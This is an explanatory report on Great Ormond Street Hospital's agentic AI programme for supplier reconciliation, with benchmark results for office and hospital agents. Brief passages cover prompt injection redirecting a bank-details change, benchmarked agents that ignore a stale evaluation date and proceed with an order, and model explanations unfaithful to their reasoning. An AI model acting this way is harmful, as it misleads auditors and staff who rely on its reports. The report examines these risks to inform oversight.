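# Great Ormond Street Hospital's Agentic AI Programme

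## The programme at Great Ormond Street and what is known about it

Agentic Hospital is a 15-month programme at Great Ormond Street Hospital (GOSH), a children's hospital in central London. The hospital is developing AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model and other software to carry out multi-step tasks within set limits. It runs them alongside staff who already do the same work by hand, to test whether the agents are accurate, reliable and helpful. Hyland, a US firm that sells document management software, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, are taking part. NHS England is helping to fund the programme. The partners announced it on 24 November 2026, and GOSH has not yet published any results.

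GOSH has cared for seriously ill children since 1852 and now treats about 750 a day, according to Robinson (2026), in *GOSH & AWS Partner to Advance AI in Paediatric Healthcare*. It is a National Health Service (NHS) trust, a public body that runs one or more hospitals or other health services in England. NHS England, the national body that funds the programme, issues guidance to trusts and compares them. In early 2026 its board was planning league tables and a dashboard of monthly performance figures, and was discussing who should own the benefits of technology, according to HTN's *NHS England board updates on productivity, league tables reporting, and digital funding* (2026). NHS England therefore has its own reasons for wanting to know whether software saves staff time.

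DRIVE, the hospital's Data Research, Innovation and Virtual Environments unit, runs the programme. GOSH's *8 years of advancing care through data and innovation* (2026) reports that DRIVE has provided secure data access for 500 research projects and that its analytics group has helped to free about 100 inpatient beds a month. DRIVE has also taken at least one AI product from trial to routine use. It led a London-wide evaluation of AI scribes, which GOSH then adopted in its outpatient clinics.

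### Agents and generative AI

That scribe, TORTUS, is a good example of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to a request. HTN's *GOSH goes live with AI scribe in outpatient services* (2025) reported that GOSH introduced it in outpatient services in October 2025. The software drafts the clinical note from the conversation in a consultation and takes no further action. The clinician decides what happens to the draft.

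ICT&health's *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI* (2026) describes AI agents as systems that coordinate several tasks, interact with information systems and execute workflows within predefined rules and safeguards. The hospital's first example is supplier reconciliation, in which the agent compares a supplier's statement of what GOSH owes with the hospital's own invoices and picks out the lines that differ.

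These categories overlap, because most current agents contain a generative model. The difference lies in the software around the model, which determines what the system can open and change before a person looks at the result. A scribe that also booked the follow-up appointment would count as an agent. What a system may do without a person's approval therefore matters more to a hospital than whether it is called an agent.

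### What the partners announced

Hyland announced the programme on 24 November in a press release, *Great Ormond Street Hospital announces first-of-its-kind agentic AI programme* (2026). GOSH published its own notice under nearly the same headline, and "first-of-its-kind" is the partners' description of their own work. The longest press account, Robinson's *AWS, GOSH & Hyland Partner on Agentic AI Hospital Initiative* (2026), appeared on 26 November and gives the programme's end date as October 2027.

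Robinson gives no start date, but fifteen months before October 2027 is July or August 2026. If both figures are exact, work had been under way for three or four months when the public heard of it, and about eleven months remained. The partners may have spent those first months on contracts and design, or the hospital may already have had agents reading real invoices.

Hyland is designing and building the platform with GOSH teams, while AWS is providing technical guidance and credits for its own cloud computing services. According to Robinson, the reason for this arrangement is that it gives GOSH specialist skills that would be difficult and costly to develop alone. That seems right as far as it goes, since a children's hospital is not going to write its own agent platform, and if it waited until it could, another trust would run the test first.

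GOSH is running the programme in phases in real hospital settings, starting with administrative functions such as finance, according to Telecompaper's *GOSH launches 'Agentic Hospital' project with AWS, Hyland*. ICT&health reports that the first phase has two administrative applications, one of which is supplier reconciliation. The existing manual processes remain in place, and GOSH intends to assess accuracy, reliability and operational impact before it considers wider use. As long as the hospital relies on the manual process, an agent that misreads an invoice does very little harm, because the finance team still has its own result and the evaluators can record the error.

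The partners say they aim to establish governance for agents, gather evidence of their value, and arrive at standards that the rest of the NHS could use. Governance means rules about what an agent may do, who answers for it and how it is checked. A hospital can write such rules on schedule however well or badly the agents perform, but evidence of value depends on measurement, which may produce poor results or none. The programme could therefore finish in October 2027 with a thorough governance framework but little evidence of whether the agents were useful, and standards for other trusts would then rest mostly on the framework.

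The partners' reasons for the programme also don't quite match the work it starts with. ICT&health mentions that 31 percent of NHS employees reported work-related burnout in the 2025 staff survey. Robinson cites a survey by Heidi, a company that sells an AI scribe, in which clinicians spent an average of 1.3 hours a day on administration. But the first agents reconcile supplier statements, which clinicians don't do. If the agents work perfectly, finance staff will gain time, and any benefit to nurses or patients will have to come through the budget or later phases. Finance is a sensible place to start because mistakes there are easier to correct than mistakes in a drug chart, but even good early results will provide little evidence about clinicians' workload.

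### The hospital's earlier plans

GOSH wrote its first AI strategy in May 2025, to cover the years to 2028. *An AI Strategy for Great Ormond Street Hospital for Children* (Taylor and Coker, 2025), written by the hospital's director of innovation and its chief information officer, sets three priorities: better clinical decisions, more efficient operations, and better non-clinical workflows. It plans pilots in diagnostics, scheduling and administration in the first year, followed by an expansion phase that includes financial management and partnerships with industry. The Agentic Hospital programme falls at about the start of that phase.

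Taylor and Coker list six types of AI in an appendix, and agents are not among them, but some of the work they plan is agent work. They want software to add patients to a waiting list based on clinic notes, for instance, and to close the record that tracks a patient's wait for treatment once the hospital has discharged that patient to a GP. Both jobs involve reading something, drawing a conclusion and changing a record.

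The strategy's scoring table helps to explain why a children's hospital might start in the accounts office. Taylor and Coker score each use of AI from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, for a maximum of 35. Claims processing and fraud detection scores only 1 for clinical impact but totals 30, because it scores 5 on five of the other six criteria, including feasibility and data protection. AI for radiology totals 29, even with a 5 for clinical impact. Supplier reconciliation is not in the table, and GOSH has not said that the table led to the choice. But a method that gives clinical impact one-seventh of the weight will tend to favour back-office tasks, which are easier to automate and less likely to hurt anyone.

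In the foreword, Matthew Shaw, then the chief executive, wrote that "AI is not ready to make autonomous decision making". Eighteen months later, under a new chief executive, Karl Munslow-Ong, the hospital is testing software whose appeal is its ability to act. The two positions are compatible as long as a person decides what happens to each agent's output, but they would conflict if GOSH let an agent release a payment or alter a record unsupervised. Taylor and Coker require qualified healthcare professionals to supervise clinical AI. Their guidance on finance is less specific. They adopt the principle of "meaningful human control at the right stages" from the UK government's AI Playbook and add that budgeting software should support decisions, not replace the people who make them. The programme will have to settle which stages are the right ones for an agent that processes invoices.

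Taylor and Coker also promised that GOSH would set clear metrics for its AI projects and review progress against them. They said clinical scientists would test AI before, during and after its introduction, and that the hospital would be open about how well its systems worked. These commitments predate the agent programme but do not exclude it, so they are a fair standard for judging it.

In the strategy, Taylor and Coker cite an early pilot of AI scribes that found consultations were 10 percent shorter on average. They set that figure beside the 240,000 outpatient appointments GOSH handled in 2024 and write of significant operational savings. The pilot covered 5,000 patients across London, of whom only 100 were at GOSH, according to the hospital's web version of the strategy, *Our AI Strategy for 2025*. By the time the scribe went live, HTN reported a figure of 8.2 percent, based on more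 than 17,000 interactions at nine sites. That drop is small, and the larger problem is that a shorter appointment produces a saving only if the clinic sees another patient or somebody goes home on time. A percentage of minutes doesn't show whether either happened, and the same will be true of minutes saved on invoices.

### The suppliers' history with the hospital

Both companies had earlier ties to GOSH. Hyland (2018) announced in June of that year that the hospital had chosen OnBase, its document management system. Hyland and GOSH later built a tool on OnBase called Mind Palace, which Hyland says holds clinical guidelines, policies and procedures. In 2024, AWS gave the hospital a grant to develop an AI tool for spotting wrist fractures in children's X-rays. GOSH (2024) reported that it was the only hospital outside North America to win the award.

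In early November 2026, about two weeks before the agent programme became public, the hospital and AWS renewed their partnership in a contract that Telecompaper's *AWS signs collaboration agreement with Great Ormond Street Hospital* calls a Strategic Collaboration Agreement. It runs to 2030 and covers clinical care, operations, research and education, and leaders from both organisations govern it jointly, according to Robinson. Shiren Patel, the hospital's head of innovation technology and data research, told Robinson that the aim was to build the skills and governance "needed to evaluate and adopt new technologies effectively".

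That sentence includes both evaluating and adopting, and the two aims can conflict. GOSH will decide in late 2027 whether the agents were worth it. They will be running on the infrastructure of AWS, with which GOSH has already planned its work to the end of the decade, under an agreement that outlasts the agent programme by more than two years. None of the press accounts mentions a trial of a rival platform alongside Hyland's. The programme can therefore show whether these agents do better than the manual process, but it is not set up to show whether another supplier's agents would do better still.

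### What the people involved expect

Shankar Sridharan, the hospital's chief clinical information officer, calls agentic AI "a fundamental shift in how hospitals could operate". He expects it to make workflows more efficient, free up staff and eventually improve care. In the same statement, which Robinson quotes, he says the challenge includes both getting the technology to work and "ensuring it can operate safely, reliably and at scale".

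Jitesh Ghai, Hyland's chief executive, goes further, describing the work as "a governed foundation that lets those tools actually be trusted with real work" across a whole institution, and as a blueprint showing how agents can operate safely in a complex hospital. Ash Thankey, who runs AWS's public sector business in the UK and several other markets, more modestly describes it as a chance to test ways of relieving staff of routine administration.

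Chief executives often talk this way at launches, but for a reader from another trust, Ghai's sentence is best read as a forecast. The partners would have a blueprint that demonstrates safe operation at the end if everything went well. In November 2026 they had a plan to find out whether they could produce one.

Sridharan has a post at GOSH, which runs the programme, and is national clinical lead for AI at NHS England, which helps to pay for it. He also contributed to the 2025 strategy. Hyland and AWS sell what the hospital is testing, and a good result would help them sell it to other trusts.

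Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone has acted improperly. The NHS often gives national roles to working clinicians because people who know how a ward runs give better advice, and suppliers have to be involved because nobody else can fix their product. But an evaluation of this sort involves dozens of small decisions with no obviously right answer. Suppose an agent receives 100 supplier statements, passes the ten hardest back to staff, and gets 88 of the remaining 90 right. Its accuracy is 98 percent if the ten are excluded and 88 percent if they are counted as failures. If Hyland repairs a fault in the sixth week, someone has to decide whether the first five weeks count. People who hope that the agents will succeed can make every such decision honestly, lean slightly the same way each time, and reach a more favourable result than someone with no stake in the outcome would.

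GOSH could deal with most of this by taking two ordinary precautions. It could publish its methods before it has results, so that nobody can choose the definition of accuracy after seeing which one makes the agents look best. It could also have someone with no stake in the outcome do the scoring, though the finance staff would still need to define a correct reconciliation, because an outsider would get that wrong. The scribe evaluation shows why independent scoring matters to other trusts. GOSH calls the results "transformative", and one of the hospital's own units led the evaluation. The description may be fair, but a trust deciding whether to buy the same product would still want an independent assessment.

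### What the public accounts leave out

Press accounts of the launch omit five facts that a reader would need to judge the eventual results. GOSH may well have settled some of them already.

- The sum of money. NHS England's contribution has no public figure attached, and neither do the AWS credits. Evidence of value needs a cost to set against the benefit, and credits complicate the matter, because a trust that copied the programme without them would face a higher bill than GOSH did.
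- The measures of success. Accuracy, reliability and operational impact are headings, and the accounts attach no threshold to any of them. Nor do they say what result would lead GOSH to stop. With about eleven months to run at the time of the announcement, there was still time to publish thresholds ahead of most of the data.
- The evaluator. DRIVE leads the programme, but whether DRIVE will also score it, or whether a university or some other outside body will, is not clear.
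- The AI models. The hospital can choose different models for different tasks through an AWS service, and the accounts name none. Developers replace their models every few months, so a result from one model may not hold for its successor, and other trusts will need to know which versions GOSH tested.
- The date of any clinical phase. The partners present administration as the place to start, which implies that clinical work may follow. They give no date for it, and no account says what the administrative agents would have to achieve first.

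## How an AI agent would do the hospital's first administrative tasks

The agents' first task, supplier reconciliation, focuses on discrepancies, which are lines where a supplier's statement and the hospital's records disagree. For example, a supplier might list five invoices when the hospital has a record of only three.

| Line | Supplier's statement | Hospital's records | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
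| 1 | £1,200 | £1,200 | £0 |
| 2 | £860 | £680 | £180 |
| 3 | £430 | £430 | £0 |
| 4 | £430 | none | £430 |
| 5 | £2,150 | none | £2,150 |
| Total | £5,070 | £2,310 | £2,760 |

Someone at the hospital swapped two digits and typed £680 for an invoice of £860. The supplier listed one £430 invoice twice, and the £2,150 invoice never reached the finance system. If the hospital ordered and received the goods on that last invoice, it owes £4,640, which is £430 less than the supplier is asking for and £2,330 more than the hospital's records show.

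### The working loop

The AI model inside an agent takes in text or images and produces text. It cannot open a file or search a database by itself, so ordinary software around the model does that. Developers equip this software with tools, such as a search of the invoice records, and give the model a description of each one. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. An agent repeats this cycle until the job ends:

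1. A member of staff or a timer starts the job with a goal, such as reconciling one supplier's October statement without changing any records.
2. The software opens the statement, and the model turns it into a list of invoice numbers, dates and amounts.
3. The model chooses an action by producing a request, for instance to find every invoice from that supplier.
4. The software checks that the agent has permission, runs the search and returns the result.
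5. The model compares the result with the goal. If something is still missing, it requests another action and the cycle goes back to step 3.
6. The agent delivers its report and stops. It passes the case to a person if it reaches a limit on the number of steps, or if it meets a decision that the hospital reserves for staff.

Since the software runs every request, the hospital can stop an agent from paying a bill in two ways. It can write "do not release payments" in the instructions, or it can leave out the payment tool. A model will usually follow the instruction, but this isn't guaranteed. If the agent has no payment tool and no other route to the payment system, it cannot pay anyone, whatever text the model produces. The hospital's most important limits therefore belong in the software.

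The loop also lets an early mistake spread. If the model misreads an invoice number in step 2, every later search uses the wrong number, and the final report may still look orderly. If an agent gets each step of a ten-step job right 99 percent of the time, and errors are independent and uncaught, it completes about 90 percent of jobs without a mistake. Good checks raise that figure, so their design matters about as much as the choice of model.

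Cal Poly DxHub's *Smarter Purchase Order Review with Agentic AI* describes such a system in a finance office. DxHub, a university innovation centre supported by AWS, built the prototype to help buyers at the University of California, San Diego, check purchase orders against the university's policies. One agent identifies the type of document and extracts its contents. Others classify how sensitive the data is, assign the order to a purchasing category, and look for the agreement that a supplier needs before it handles health information. A final agent summarises their findings, listing risks and missing information, and a human buyer makes the decision.

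The designers fixed most of the order of work in advance. The models interpret documents but have little control over what happens next, so the system is less independent than the sales literature suggests. This is probably a good thing for a hospital's accounts, because staff can test a fixed sequence one stage at a time and trace an error in the summary to the stage that caused it.

### Working through the statement

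The agent has to read the invented statement before it can reconcile it. Suppliers lay out their statements differently, and some send scans. The model could read £860 as £360, take figures from a column of running balances, or miss a second page. Checking that the five extracted amounts add up to the printed total of £5,070 would catch most of these errors, but not a misread invoice number, because the amounts would still add up.

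Next the agent searches the hospital's records for that supplier and finds three invoices worth £2,310. This search can miss invoices without producing an error message. If the finance system lists the supplier under two account numbers, perhaps because the supplier once merged with another firm, a search on one number returns only part of the history. A search limited to unpaid invoices would also miss any that the hospital paid last week. In both cases the agent would report invoices as missing when the hospital has them.

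The agent then matches the lines by invoice number. Lines 1 and 3 agree. On line 2 the invoice numbers match but the amounts differ by £180. Bookkeepers have long checked whether such a difference is divisible by nine, because swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a figure by a multiple of nine. If the digits are *a* and *b*, the difference is (10*a* + *b*) − (10*b* + *a*) = 9(*a* − *b*), multiplied by ten for each place the pair stands to the left of the units. Here the digits are 8 and 6, one place to the left, so the difference is 9 × (8 − 6) × 10 = 180.

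The test suggests swapped digits but doesn't prove them, since about one difference in nine would pass by chance. The agent has to open the original invoice to find out who made the mistake. If the invoice is for £860, the hospital typed it in wrongly, and if it is for £680, the supplier's statement is wrong. A model can easily write "likely typing error by the hospital" without opening the invoice, and a busy reader might accept that. So the report should include a link to the invoice beside the explanation, and the software could reject any explanation without one.

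If lines 3 and 4 have the same invoice number, the supplier has listed one invoice twice. If the numbers differ, the hospital may have received two deliveries at the same price and recorded only one, in which case it owes another £430. An agent that matched by amount alone could not tell these cases apart, and might match both lines to the hospital's single record and report no difference.

Nobody can fully plan the search for line 5 in advance. The agent might look for the invoice number in the finance mailbox, then for a purchase order, then for a record of delivery. It might find the invoice in the mailbox, or under another supplier's name, or nowhere. Even if it finds the invoice, somebody may have to ask the ward or laboratory whether the goods arrived. The supplier's statement doesn't prove that they did, and people do send hospitals invoices for things they never supplied. For this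 line, the agent should note what it searched and write a question for a member of staff.

Before it stops, the agent can check that its three differences add up to the whole gap (£180 + £430 + £2,150 = £2,760). This would catch the error of matching both £430 lines to one record, because the differences would then total only £2,330. But the check can pass even when the explanation is wrong. Suppose the agent misreads the invoice number on line 2 and so fails to connect the £860 with the £680. It would then report £860, £430 and £2,150 as missing from the hospital's records, and £680 as missing from the supplier's statement. Those figures also account for the gap (£860 + £430 + £2,150 − £680 = £2,760), so the check would pass and the finance team would look for an invoice that was already in the system.

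A finance officer could make any of these mistakes too, and controlled tests are needed to show how often agents make them. But an officer who has dealt with a supplier for years will remember, for example, that it always lists the Christmas delivery twice. An agent has that information only if someone has written it down where the software can find it.

### When fixed rules are enough

Hospitals could automate bookkeeping long before language models existed. In rule-based automation, a programmer writes out every step. For example, if the invoice number and the amount both agree, the program marks the line as matched, and otherwise it puts the line on a list for staff. The program always gives the same result for the same data. It is cheap to run, and a programmer can find the rule that caused a mistake.

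Such a program would find all three discrepancies in the invented statement (£180, £430 and £2,150). A spreadsheet formula would find them too, provided that the supplier sent the statement as structured data with an invoice number on every line. The case for an agent therefore depends on the work before the comparison, which is reading statements in many layouts, and the work after it, which is finding out why the lines differ.

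Becker's Hospital Review's *What agentic AI actually means for healthcare operations* (2026) defines agentic AI by its capacity to reason, act across systems and handle exceptions. Exceptions make rule-based software expensive to maintain. For example, if one supplier writes an invoice number as "INV/00417" and the hospital records it as "417", a programmer has to add a rule to remove the letters and zeros. If another supplier puts the year in front, the programmer has to add a second rule, and a new invoice layout can break the existing ones. A language model would probably recognise both versions of the number without a new rule, though it might also match two numbers that merely look alike.

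Fixed rules are enough when documents arrive in a stable format, staff can define a match exactly, and exceptions are rare enough to handle by hand. An agent is worth trying when documents vary and each step depends on what the previous one found, as in the search for the £2,150 invoice. Most finance departments have both kinds of work, so the best design probably combines the two methods. The model would read the statement, fixed rules would do the matching and the sums, and the model would then investigate only the unmatched lines. It would investigate three of the five lines in the example, and almost none on a long statement with few errors.

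The announced comparison is between agents and the existing manual process. If the agents save time, it won't show how much of that time a simple matching program could have saved at a fraction of the cost. GOSH could find out with little effort by running such a program on the same statements. If the program did nearly as well, other trusts could avoid an expensive purchase.

### Which actions carry more risk

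An agent that has found a discrepancy could respond in several ways, some much harder to undo than others. This table ranks them from least to most risky.

| Action | A possible mistake in the example | What it takes to put right |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a line for staff | The agent flags line 3, which is correct | A member of staff spends a few minutes checking it |
| Email the supplier | The agent disputes line 4, although the hospital had two deliveries | An apology, and perhaps a delay in finding the truth |
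| Change a record | The agent changes £860 to £680 on the wrong invoice | Someone has to notice, then restore the old figure |
| Release a payment | The agent pays the £430 twice | The hospital has to ask for its money back |

Flagging is at the top because a false alarm wastes only a little time, but a missed discrepancy is more serious. If the agent overlooks the duplicate and nobody else reads the statement, the hospital could pay £430 that it doesn't owe. While staff still do the whole job by hand, they have a good chance of catching the duplicate. Once they look only at the lines the agent flags, they are unlikely to catch it, so the agent becomes riskier even though neither it nor its tools have changed.

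An email sent by an agent can take a mistake outside the hospital. A supplier may treat the message as the trust's official position, and the message may reveal information that the supplier should not have. It is safer for the agent to draft the message and for a member of staff to read and send it.

The risk of changing a record depends heavily on the record. Correcting £680 to £860 affects one invoice, while changing a supplier's bank details redirects every later payment meant for that supplier. Fraudsters often email finance departments to request such a change. An agent that could edit bank details after reading an email would be more dangerous than one that could release a single payment of £430, especially because of prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats text in a document as an instruction. Record changes could also spoil the programme's test, because if agents edit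 the ledger while staff are using it for the manual process, the two results are no longer independent.

Finance departments already guard against some of these errors by dividing the work. The person who enters an invoice does not approve its payment, so a mistake or fraud has to get past two people. A single agent with permission to do both jobs would remove that protection. Two agents running on the same model might not restore it, because they could misread a document in the same way. For payments, a person should still do at least one of the two checks.

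As ICT&health describes it, the first task only requires flagging. But according to Robinson, the platform's document layer is meant to let agents complete tasks "from start to finish", and a finished reconciliation includes correcting the record and paying the supplier. Both descriptions can be accurate if staff take the last steps or if GOSH adds permissions gradually. Each new permission would require evidence that the agent can perform that particular action safely, since being good at spotting a wrong figure doesn't show that it can safely correct one.

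### The platform

Three products handle different parts of the loop. Hyland's Content Innovation Cloud gives agents access to documents, Amazon Bedrock supplies the AI models, and Hyland's AI Control Tower oversees what the agents do. Most of the public detail comes from the companies' announcements and trade coverage of them, so it is better evidence of what the products are for than of how well they work.

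Hyland announced the Content Innovation Cloud in 2024. *Hyland Community Live 2025*, by analysts at the technology research firm Forrester, describes it as a set of services that work with any of Hyland's document stores, including OnBase, which GOSH chose in 2018. It also describes a planned addition, the Enterprise Context Engine, which records how documents, decisions and processes relate to one another. Hyland (2026) announced in June that the engine was generally available. For a reconciliation agent, the useful relationships would link a supplier to its purchase orders, deliveries, invoices and payments. With those links, the agent might find the £2,150 invoice in one step. The engine will be of little use if hospital staff have recorded the links badly.

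Giving agents wide access to documents also creates a privacy risk. Hyland's overview of the platform shows connections to finance systems and electronic patient records, and Digital Health reported that GOSH's OnBase contract included integration with its patient record system, from the US company Epic. It is unclear from public accounts whether the new agents will use GOSH's OnBase document store. If they do, a finance agent and a child's medical documents could end up on connected systems. Reconciling invoices doesn't require clinical letters, so GOSH should make sure that the finance agent's searches can't return them.

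Because Bedrock offers a choice of models, the hospital could use a cheap one to read clear statements and a more capable one for the lines that don't match. The San Diego prototype used Claude Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, through the same service. Mixing models can reduce costs, but it makes faults harder to trace. If the cheap model misreads £860 and the more capable one then writes a clear explanation of the resulting discrepancy, staff see only the explanation and not the misreading that caused it.

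That is one reason to keep an audit trail, a record of what a system read, decided and did. Hyland says its Control Tower lets an organisation observe its agents in real time. It sits on top of the Enterprise Agent Mesh, a layer for overseeing how agents operate and work together. Forrester's *Hyland CommunityLive 2026* lists the Mesh as generally available. Hyland introduced the Control Tower on 1 June 2026. If the GOSH programme began in July or August, the tool for supervising its agents was at most three months old then.

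Watching agents in real time is useful, but an auditor usually arrives months later. To reconstruct the mistake on line 2, an auditor would need the statement as the agent received it, the figures the model extracted, each search with its result, the model's name and version, and the name of anyone who approved the outcome. In the San Diego prototype, each agent also gives a short explanation with its decision, which helps a buyer review the work. These explanations are weaker evidence, because a model can produce a convincing reason that had little to do with how it reached its answer. An auditor would find the cause of the mistake faster from a log entry showing that the agent never opened the invoice than from any explanation by the model.

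Customers can also connect their own software to the platform's content and governance functions without using Hyland's screens, according to IT Brief New Zealand. In principle, GOSH could use that route to test another company's agent on the same documents and under similar controls. The programme currently lacks such a comparison, and this route might make one fairly easy to add.

The San Diego prototype is the best public evidence that people can build this kind of system on AWS. Students developed it, and the centre shares the code. However, Cal Poly DxHub gives no figures for accuracy or time saved, so the prototype shows that the approach is feasible but not how reliable it is. It also provides little evidence about Hyland's products, which it did not use.

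The public figures for the first administrative tasks are forecasts. In June, Hyland announced a packaged product called Agentic Accounts Payable and projected that it would process invoices up to ten times faster, cut the cost of each by 60 percent and pay for itself in six months. It also announced a product called Agentic Hospital, which it projected would assemble referrals up to five times faster and make the intake of records 60 percent more efficient. The GOSH programme took the same name nearly six months later. However, the hospital's own teams are helping to build its platform, which suggests it is more than an off-the-shelf package. If GOSH tests a heavily adapted version, another trust that buys the standard product may not get the same results.

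Hyland's overview also quotes a survey, which Hyland commissioned from Forrester's consulting arm, in which only 17 percent of organisations described their AI agents as fully aware of context. The figure supports Hyland's argument that agents need better access to documents, but "fully aware of context" is a loose standard, and agents that fall short of it may still do their jobs well.

Even if the accounts payable projections prove correct, they cover only the time and cost of processing an invoice. Reconciliation is a different job, which means checking a supplier's statement for invoices that the hospital has lost, mistyped or never received. GOSH could halve the cost of processing each invoice without finding out what happened to the one for £2,150.

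## Controlled tests of AI agents on office and hospital tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Every agent gets the same tasks, so researchers can compare models and follow their progress. None of the scores below comes from Hyland's platform, and GOSH has not named its models, so the scores are only a rough guide to what the hospital's agents might do. Scores from before 2026 are out of date, and even those from last spring are for models that developers have since replaced.

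### Bookkeeping and reconciliation

APEX-Accounting is the benchmark closest to the programme's first task. Mercor, a company that sells expert-written tasks for training and testing AI, built it with the finance software firm Ramp. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes 160 tasks in ten invented companies, each at the end of an accounting month. In 61 of them, the agent has to reconcile two sources and explain or correct the differences. The agent gets a short request with no list of files, and it typically has to find and read seven or eight documents.

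Accountants wrote roughly 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each task, and a separate AI model marks the agent's final answer against them. In July 2026 the best agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 percent of the criteria overall and 59.4 percent on reconciliation, but it met every criterion on only 9.5 percent of attempts.

Partial credit can be misleading in this kind of work. In one published example, an agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile a law firm's record of costs advanced for clients with the firm's main accounts. Both showed a balance of zero, so the agent reported that they agreed. But the firm had put $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees in the wrong account, an error that comparing the balances could not reveal. The agent had found the bills but never opened the document explaining how to treat them. It still met 11 of the 24 criteria, for a score of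 46 percent, although a finance team relying on its report would have closed the case without correcting the error.

Benchek and colleagues did not have accountants take the whole test, but they asked independent experts to solve 20 tasks from scratch to check the answer keys. The experts disagreed with the keys on only 3 of 276 criteria, so a competent accountant with enough time would probably score close to 100 percent. An older test, AccountingBench (2025), compared agents with a qualified accountant on one real company's books.

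By November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 71.5 percent, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. Mercor had meanwhile cut the benchmark to 100 tasks and started to penalise agents that offer several answers to one question, so the 15-point rise is not an exact measure of progress. Mercor sums up the new results by saying that agents "cannot yet reliably close the books".

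GOSH has not announced a comparison between agents and fixed rules, but *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) compared them on audits of invented Brazilian companies. The researchers generated a year of accounts for each company, planted errors, and scored each audit in money. A missed error cost the expected fine or tax bill, and a false alarm cost 250 reais (R$250) of an accountant's time. With clean documents, a strong set of fixed rules lost an average of R$108 per company, while the best agent lost R$5,699. With badly scanned documents, the rules lost R$4,937 and the best agent lost R$5,986. The gap narrowed because the rules depended on text that the software could no longer read properly.

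In a later round, Theodoro and Theodoro added an agent to look for errors that the rules had missed. It found 9 real errors and raised 123 false alarms. The cheapest arrangement used a model only to transcribe each page and left the checking to the rules. The researchers call these results exploratory. They wrote both the errors and the rules, so the results probably overstate how well the rules work. When they changed the date format on a delivery stamp, the rules missed all 15 of the affected errors and an agent caught all 15. A programmer could fix that with one new rule, but only after someone noticed the problem.

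### General office work

Agents do much better on short, well-defined office jobs. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) tested them on 690 tasks involving a calendar, an inbox, customer records, a project board and website statistics. A program compares the final state of these databases with the correct one, so an agent can complete a task in any way, but an email to the wrong person counts against it. In 2024 the best agent completed 43 percent of the tasks and did something harmful on 26 percent. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7 percent and did something harmful on 1.9 percent, or about 13 tasks. Styles and Miller give no human score, so it is unclear whether an office worker would do better.

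Some of the remaining mistakes would matter in a finance office. Most of WorkBench's search tools return at most five results, a limit given in their descriptions. Agents sometimes treat the first five results as the complete list anyway, which could also lead them to miss an invoice during reconciliation.

APEX-Agents, another Mercor benchmark, has longer tasks that bankers, management consultants and lawyers wrote from their own work. The agent has to gather information from emails, spreadsheets and documents, and some tasks would take a professional several hours. In January, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best agent fully solved 24.0 percent of the tasks on a single attempt. In September, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reported a best score of 68.6 percent on a revised version. Part of that rise came from clearer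 tasks. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* shows 84.2 percent in November, but this is the average share of criteria met, an easier standard than a fully correct answer.

### Patient records and hospital administration

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a simulated electronic record system with 100 patients and 300 tasks that doctors wrote. An agent might have to look up a laboratory result or order potassium at the right dose. It reads and changes the record through the same kind of software requests that real systems use. The newest scores, reported in *Cura 1T* (July 2026), are 94.0 percent for a medical model, 97.3 percent for a version with extra training for this test, and 93.7 percent for the best general model in the comparison.

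Before that training, the medical model often chose the right clinical action but sent the record system a request with a missing field or a wrong code. These errors are less of a concern because the system rejects the request and someone can see that it failed. The scores may still overstate the agents' ability, since the 300 tasks come from only ten templates, as *PhysicianBench* (2026) points out. An agent that learns one template can pass about 30 more tasks. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, a second version of the test makes such learning easier by adding instructions to the agent's memory after each failure.

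*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on administrative work. Its 135 tasks, such as requesting an insurer's approval or appealing against a refused claim, use imitations of a record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. An NHS hospital does far less insurance work than an American one, but its staff also copy information between systems that don't connect. The tasks contain 1,698 checks in total, and an agent must pass every check in a task to complete it. In April 2026, the best agent completed 36.3 percent of the tasks. Billing experts reviewed a sample of the tasks for realism, but Bedi and colleagues did not measure how often staff complete them.

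The newest score, 51.9 percent, appears in Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench*, a list from June 2026. Anthropic ran the test itself with a different set-up and warns against comparing the score directly with the earlier results.

One failure in these tests is directly relevant to GOSH's plans. Stanford Medicine's *The $1 trillion problem AI still can't yet solve* (2026) describes an equipment order that requires a recent face-to-face evaluation. The document in the patient's chart is more than six months old, so the agent should stop and record why. Many agents can read the date but continue with the order anyway. An accounts agent would make the same mistake if it found no record of a delivery and approved the invoice regardless.

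### Why average success is not reliability

Two agents that each get 80 percent of supplier statements right may not be equally useful to the hospital. If the first always succeeds with the same eight suppliers out of ten and always fails with the other two, the hospital could give it those eight and leave the other two with staff. If the second has an 80 percent chance of success with every supplier, every month, staff would have to check all of its work.

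Longer jobs are more likely to contain a mistake. If a job has *k* independent steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed is *pᵏ*. With 20 steps at 99 percent each, that is 0.99²⁰ = 0.82, so nearly one job in five contains a mistake.

| Success at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
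| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

In practice, the steps of a task are not independent. In the test by Bedi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 82.8 percent of the individual checks. Tasks had 12.6 checks on average, so if errors were independent, the agent would have completed about 9 percent of tasks correctly (0.828 to the power of 12.6 is about 0.09). It actually completed 26.7 percent. Part of the difference arises because tasks vary in length and short ones are easier to complete. Errors also cluster within tasks. An agent that opens the wrong patient's chart, for example, will fail most of the later checks in that task, but the mistake doesn't affect the next task. The formula therefore shows why long tasks are risky, but it is a poor way to predict how many tasks a particular agent will complete.

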